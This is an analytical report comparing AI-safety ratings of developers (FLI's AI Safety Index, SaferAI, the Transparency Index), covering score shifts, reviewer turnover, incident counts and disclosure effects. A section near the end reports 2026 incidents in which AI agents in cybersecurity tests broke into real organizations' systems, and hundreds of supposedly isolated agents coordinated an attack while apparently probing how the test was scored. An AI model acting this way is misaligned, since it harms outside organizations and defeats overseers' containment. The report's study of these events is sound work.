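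At the other end of the scale, Mistral's only listed incident is a theft of its own source code, which provides little evidence about whether its models harm people.

The response half of the indicator may favor large companies. OpenAI told the institute that it has staff on call for incidents and can quickly withdraw a model worldwide. Researchers who found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet could not find a security contact and had to guess employees' LinkedIn addresses. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour but never replied.

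### Counts and rates

The institute does not mention any adjustment for the number of users, whereas LSEG gives each controversy less weight if the company is large. Reviewers can adjust for this themselves, but nothing shows whether they do.

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers with identical safety practices, each cause one serious incident a year per 100 million users. Alder has 500 million users and Birch has 5 million. On average, Alder will have five incidents a year and Birch will have one every 20 years. If incidents happen independently, the chance of a year without any is:

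chance of no incidents = e^(-expected number)

That is 0.7% for Alder and 95% for Birch. A reviewer who counts incidents will almost always conclude that Birch is safer.

Dividing incident counts by the number of users removes this bias but makes small developers' rates unreliable. In most years Birch's rate will be zero, but a single incident in a year would raise it to 20 per 100 million users, 20 times Alder's. A year without incidents is weak evidence that Birch is safe, because even a true rate of 60 per 100 million would produce such a year about 5% of the time. Rates are therefore informative for the largest developers but nearly useless for the smallest, unless raters combine many years of data or include less serious incidents.

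Calculating incident rates would also require usage data, which companies rarely publish in comparable form. The data would need to cover time spent as well as the number of users, because someone who uses a chatbot for hours a day is exposed to more risk than someone who asks it one question a week. Developers that release their model weights, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, cannot know how many people use their models. Even with perfect usage data, incident rates would not correct for the heavier news coverage of large companies.

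A rate is a fairer measure of how carefully a company works, but a count is still the right measure for some purposes. A government deciding where to send inspectors, for example, should care about total harm, and Alder causes 100 times as much as Birch.

### Military contracts

The other new indicator covers a company's military work and its policies on such work. Large or highly capable developers have more opportunities for it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

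The equivalent of a rate here might be the share of a company's revenue from defense. For Mistral it is 10% to 15%. A $200 million contract would be about 1.5% of OpenAI's mid-2025 annual revenue, so this measure would make Mistral, rather than the larger company, look more involved. But a share of revenue measures dependence on military customers, not harm. According to press reports cited by the institute, Anthropic's Claude may have been involved in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. If the reports are right, the small share of Anthropic's revenue from such work would not excuse the company.

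Anthropic received the domain's highest grade despite these reports. Reviewers criticized its military work but praised its benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance.

### How far the domain moves an overall score

Because the domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, raising a company's domain grade by one step, such as from C to C+, adds about 0.05 to that score. Going from F to A+ adds 0.72. If reviewers gave all nine indicators equal weight, the four sets of tests combined could move an overall score by up to 0.32, and the indicators for incidents and military work combined could move it by up to 0.16.

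The domain's actual effect is smaller. The table shows each company's estimated score based on the other five domains alone. The institute seems to round domain scores down to letter grades, so the true figures could be up to 0.06 lower, or up to 0.14 lower for companies with an F.

| Company | Overall score | Without Current Harms | Effect of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.65 | +0.01 |
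| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.34 | -0.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44 | -0.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.72 | +0.16 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.70 | +0.17 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.78 | -0.13 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42 | +0.05 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.40 | -0.07 |

The top four would keep their places without the domain, but xAI would probably rise from seventh to fifth. Its test results are similar to Google DeepMind's, so its F must come mostly from other evidence. Reviewers pointed to reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualized images of real people, including children. Researchers estimated that it produced about three million sexualized images in under two weeks. With a C instead of an F, xAI would have scored about 0.98 overall.

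The rank correlation between a company's mid-2026 value and its grade is 0.54 for Current Harms, 0.59 for Existential Safety and between 0.81 and 0.87 for the other four domains. Benchmarks may partly explain the lower correlations, because they don't require a large staff to write documents.

The new indicators may also have weakened the link with size. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) graded the domain without them. For the eight companies in both editions, using the same mid-2026 values, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Much of the drop comes from Meta, whose grade fell from D+ to D-. The jury verdict could explain the lower grade, but so could the lack of any test results for Meta's new model.

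## Do scores follow changes in safety practice?

Scores follow changes in practice only loosely. Over a year of the AI Safety Index, most companies' scores changed so little that a change of reviewers could explain the difference. In seven cases where a company had weakened a safety practice, the grade for the relevant area fell in two, stayed the same in two and rose in three. Scores also did not predict the break-ins by AI agents in mid-2026, although this may be partly because the top-rated companies had better monitoring and disclosure. The best evidence that ratings change behavior is about what companies disclose.

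### A year of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025 and has graded all of them twice since.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.58 |
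| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | – |

The average score for the seven companies rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. Six of the seven scores rose in the second half of 2025, and all but Meta's fell in the first half of 2026. The order hardly changed between the first and last editions (rank correlation 0.89), with xAI's drop below Meta and Z.ai the only difference.

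Growth in revenue doesn't explain which companies improved. By estimates from Epoch AI, PitchBook and Voronoi, Anthropic's annualized revenue roughly tripled or quadrupled between mid-2025 and early 2026, while OpenAI's grew by 54% to 85%. Alphabet and Meta were already far larger and grew much more slowly. Among these four, the companies that grew more slowly tended to gain more points. The rank correlation between growth and change in score is -0.8 if Meta grew faster than Alphabet and -1 if Alphabet grew faster. A random ordering of four companies would produce a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction a third of the time, so this is not evidence that growth harms safety. Anthropic also started with the highest score, which may have made further gains harder. This comparison excludes xAI because most of its reported revenue comes from the social network X.

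The Future of Life Institute's rules for choosing companies for its index give a rough idea of which ones gained or lost ground in capability. In October 2025 Meta had no model in the top ten on the Arena leaderboard, and the institute kept it in the index as an exception. By April 2026 DeepSeek needed the exception and Meta apparently didn't. Between those two editions Meta's safety score rose by 0.22 and DeepSeek's fell by 0.55, which is consistent with safety scores following capability. But xAI's score fell by more than 40%, even though it had the second-highest Arena rating in March 2026.

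Anthropic's safety score did not follow capability either. It changed by 0.01, although the Future of Life Institute reports that the company's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance in the first half of 2026.

A company's score can stay the same while the risk from its models grows. If the models get much better at hacking and the company's precautions don't change, serious harm becomes more likely. The institute asks reviewers to apply fixed standards, so a company that repeats last year's tests and policies can expect the same grade unless reviewers decide that stronger models call for stronger precautions.

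### New reviewers and new indicators

Six reviewers graded the July 2025 edition, eight graded the December edition and seven graded the latest one. Only four people served on all three panels. Between the last two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined.

Such changes can move a score by themselves. Suppose eight reviewers give a company an average of 2.0, and the two who leave had each given it 3.0. The other six must have averaged 1.67. If the newcomer gives the company 2.0, the new average is:

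(6 × 1.67 + 2.0) / 7 = 1.71

In this example, the score drops by 0.29 although no reviewer has changed their mind. Apart from xAI's fall, no company's score changed by that much over the year. The example is fairly extreme, but a domain grade can depend on very few people, since in December the institute required only three reviewers per domain. The institute could remove most of this problem by also publishing the average change among reviewers who graded both editions, which wouldn't reveal individual grades.

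The number of indicators also rose, from 33 to 35 to 37. In December the institute replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with the CAIS tests, because it could not repeat the original two on newer models. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments, such as signing the EU's Code of Practice.

The institute also moved lobbying from the governance domain to Information Sharing. In the December edition, it advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state AI laws and described Anthropic as relatively supportive of such laws. Taking lobbying out of governance should therefore have helped the first two companies' governance grades and hurt Anthropic's. OpenAI's grade did rise from C- to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D to C-, while Anthropic's fell from A- to B-. New facts probably contributed too, since Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing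 policy for the first time.

Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek (+0.65) and Z.ai (+0.50), made the largest gains of 2025. That December, the grading sheets included an explanation of Chinese regulation for the first time, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel. Reviewers gave credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labels on AI-generated content. Some of the improvement was real, as Z.ai had begun letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. The explanation of Chinese law was still in the grading sheets and Zeng was still on the panel in July 2026, when DeepSeek lost most of its gain, so these two changes can't account for all of the movement in scores.

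Comparing each company's scores over time provides another check on whether answering the institute's survey raises them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer in July 2025 but did in December. Their scores rose by 0.03 and 0.32, compared with an average of 0.27 for the other five companies. In July 2026, Meta began answering and was the only company to improve, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell by 0.52. The 2025 changes suggest that answering does not raise scores, but the 2026 changes suggest that it raises them substantially, though Meta had also published a fuller safety framework and run more tests.

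### Seven steps backward

The table lists seven cases in which a company dropped or weakened a safety practice, and gives the company's grades in the relevant domain in the editions before and after the change.

| Company and change | Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ran no human uplift trial in its latest round of tests | Risk Assessment | C+ | B |
| Anthropic began training on users' conversations by default | Current Harms | B- | C+ |
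| xAI dropped capability limits from its framework | Safety Frameworks | D+ | D+ |
| Anthropic weakened its pause commitment | Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI weakened its pause commitment | Safety Frameworks | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind weakened its pause commitment | Safety Frameworks | C+ | C |
| Meta weakened its pause commitment | Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- |

The first three rows compare July with December 2025, and the other four compare December 2025 with July 2026.

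In July 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with the only trials that measured biological risk using human participants. The December report listed the lack of such a trial in Anthropic's next round of testing as a deterioration, yet the company's Risk Assessment grade rose. Better work elsewhere in the domain may have outweighed the missing trial. The privacy change is the table's clearest example of a score following a change in practice, because the institute named it as one reason for Anthropic's lower grade.

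Changes to pause commitments are the most important test. Anthropic had promised to stop development unilaterally if it could not keep a model's risks acceptably low. In its February 2026 framework, it commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Anthropic's grade for its framework nevertheless rose from C+ to B-.

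The rise may have been tiny, since Anthropic's exact December score in this domain was 2.65 and a B- starts at 2.7. Reviewers also praised parts of the new framework, including outside reviews of the company's risk reports. And a single promise has little weight in a broad grade. If the pause commitment made up a tenth of the domain, going from an A to an F on it would lower the domain score by 0.4 and the overall score by 0.07. The scores didn't show the retreat, but news reports such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* picked it up from the institute's written findings.

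A conditional promise to pause is arguably no worse than an unconditional one, because a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed a pause if other leading companies join on terms that everyone can verify. The institute objects that these proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause, and that no company has agreed to go first. The comparison is also weaker for OpenAI because in April 2025 it had already given itself room to relax its requirements in response to competitors.

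xAI's case shows how a rater can miss a deletion. The AI Safety Index gave xAI's draft framework and its final one the same grade, although the final version had lost the draft's specific limits on dangerous capabilities. The institute even listed the new framework as progress and credited it with quantitative thresholds, so it must have contained other numerical limits. Someone who grades only the current text can judge what it includes, but has to compare it with the old text to find out what has gone. Stelling and colleagues note that companies often publish no log of changes or reasons for them, which makes it hard to tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

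xAI's overall score did fall sharply in 2026, for other reasons. Converted to points, its letter grades dropped by a total of 2.6 across the six domains, and governance and Information Sharing made up 2.0 of that. Both domains depend heavily on what a company discloses. The scandal over sexualized images made by xAI's Grok chatbot, which broke after evidence collection for the December edition had ended, could hardly affect the score at all. xAI already had only 0.57 points for Current Harms, so a fall to zero would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1.

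### SaferAI's changed scope

SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower marks in July 2025 than in October 2024. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in the first round but lower than Meta in the second, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

Between the two rounds, SaferAI stopped counting anything except safety frameworks, though Semafor describes the rounds as the same analysis. Companies that publish a lot of safety research, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lose the most credit under this change, so their marks could have fallen even if their practices stayed the same. Google DeepMind complained that the 2025 report did not take all its safety work into account.

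The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 in 2024, equivalent to 44%, and 34% in December 2025. The ten-point drop reflects the narrower scope, the new criteria and any real change in Anthropic's commitments. Future comparisons should be more informative because Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed.

### Why the Transparency Index rose and fell

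The average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The indicators did not change between the first two editions, so they can't explain the rise. The main difference was that companies wrote their own reports in 2024, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the new information in those reports.

The fall is harder to explain because the companies, the indicators and the reporting method all changed at once. Comparing narrower groups of companies separates some of these effects.

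| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 40.7 | -17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | -6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | -1.9 |
| Those seven without IBM and Writer | 54.4 | 42.4 | -12.0 |

About 11 points of the 17-point drop come from changes in which companies the index covered. The five that left had averaged about 63 points in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Mistral's fall from 55 points to 18 accounts for another large part. Mistral stopped writing its own report, and the index team assessed a closed-weight model instead of the open-weight one it had scored before.

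For the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the new indicators and any changes in openness together lowered the average score by two points. Some of their individual scores changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

These averages can't show how much the new indicators lowered scores. The new indicators might have lowered every company's score by ten points while extra effort by IBM and Writer offset most of the drop in the average, or they might have made little difference. The cleanest comparison would use only the nine indicators that stayed the same, but nine yes-or-no items would be weak evidence of a trend.

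Some of the decline was certainly real, because companies stopped disclosing information they used to share. Wan and colleagues list several cases. AI21 Labs no longer discloses the size of its training data or how much energy it used for training, and OpenAI no longer names the company that supplies its computing power. Meta still discloses the type of chip it trained on but not the number, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying the information was proprietary.

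The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 points in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. By this measure the industry lost a little over half of its gains, though the index had also become stricter. Growth doesn't explain these changes either, since OpenAI lost 13 points between 2023 and 2025 and Anthropic gained 10 while both were growing very fast.

### Do high scores predict less trouble?

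In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading developers broke into other organizations' computer systems while taking cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

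Anthropic disclosed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, and found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

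The four affected developers were the highest-rated of the nine in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, which used evidence collected before any of the incidents became public. This would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Taken at face value, the result means that developers with higher safety ratings are more likely to have break-ins.

The public record is a poor measure of how often break-ins happen, however, because an incident becomes known only if someone notices and reports it:

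chance of a public incident = chance it happens × chance someone notices × chance someone reports it

Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of a break-in during a year, a 90% chance of noticing it and a 90% chance of reporting it once noticed. Its chance of a public incident is about 16%. A careless developer has a 60% chance of a break-in, but only a 30% chance of noticing it and a 20% chance of then reporting it, so its chance of a public incident is 3.6%. Judged by public incidents, the careless developer looks more than four times as safe, even though it is three times as likely to have a break-in.

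The four companies probably also had more opportunities for things to go wrong. A model has to be good at hacking to break into a well-defended system, and only a company that runs demanding hacking tests will give an agent the chance to try. A developer with weaker models and few tests could avoid this kind of incident without taking any precautions. To compare companies fairly, a researcher would need to know how many agents each had tested, for how long and under what monitoring.

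None of this shows that the ratings were right. Three of the four companies shared the top grade for Risk Assessment, which was only a C+, and their tests went badly wrong. The reviewers' comments came closer to describing the problem than the grades did. They had criticized the lack of independent review at nearly every company and warned that developers were paying too little attention to the risks of using models internally.

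xAI had the worst grade for Current Harms in December 2025, shortly before the scandal over Grok's images. This is only one case, and xAI's bad record already made it easy to expect trouble.

ESG researchers face a similar difficulty, even though they have far more data. Funken found no lasting link between Refinitiv's scores and controversies, but this result is hard to interpret because journalists notice more of what large companies do, just as a developer with good monitoring notices more of what its agents do. Correcting for size and transparency made the ESG scores more informative. A similar correction for AI developers would require comparing companies with similar models and monitoring, and there are too few such companies.

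### Do ratings make companies improve?

The 2024 Transparency Index provides the most direct evidence that a rating can change what companies do. Companies wrote reports at the index team's request, and every company that had also been in the first edition published new information in its report. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures accounted for about half of their total points. The request probably prompted most of the new disclosures. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

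The new information did not always reflect a change in conduct. Several companies earned points for clarifying that they used no human labor to create training data, which was presumably already true. Some gains also did not last. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The AI Safety Index's recommendations have had less visible effect. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort." It urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their whistleblowing policies. A year later only Anthropic had done so, although Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details in their survey answers. The institute also asked Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, and neither has. It asked xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's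 and OpenAI's. xAI published a final version the next month, but its grade for frameworks has since fallen.

Even Anthropic's new policy may not have resulted from the index, since employees, journalists and lawmakers were also pressing for better whistleblower protections. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed to the growing number that answer the survey. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, and five of nine did a year later. But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and a company can answer the survey without making its practices safer.

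A company can also reject the standard instead of trying to meet it. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open-weight models, whose customers decide what safeguards to add. This objection is partly valid for indicators that assume a company controls how people use its models. But releasing open weights doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta published one while releasing open-weight models.

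In 2020, Refinitiv decided to give companies zero for unreported items, which allows a better test of cause and effect. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings* followed 6,149 firms and found that those whose scores fell most later raised them more. Refinitiv's decision caused the initial drop, which makes it more likely that the later improvement was a response to the rating and not a coincidence.

But the companies that lost the most generally had the most unreported items, and those with good but unreported practices could raise their scores a great deal just by reporting them. A higher score after the change is therefore good evidence that companies care about their ratings, but much weaker evidence that they pollute less or treat their workers better. Researchers would need an outcome that companies don't report themselves, such as emissions measured by satellite, to test whether practices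 improved.
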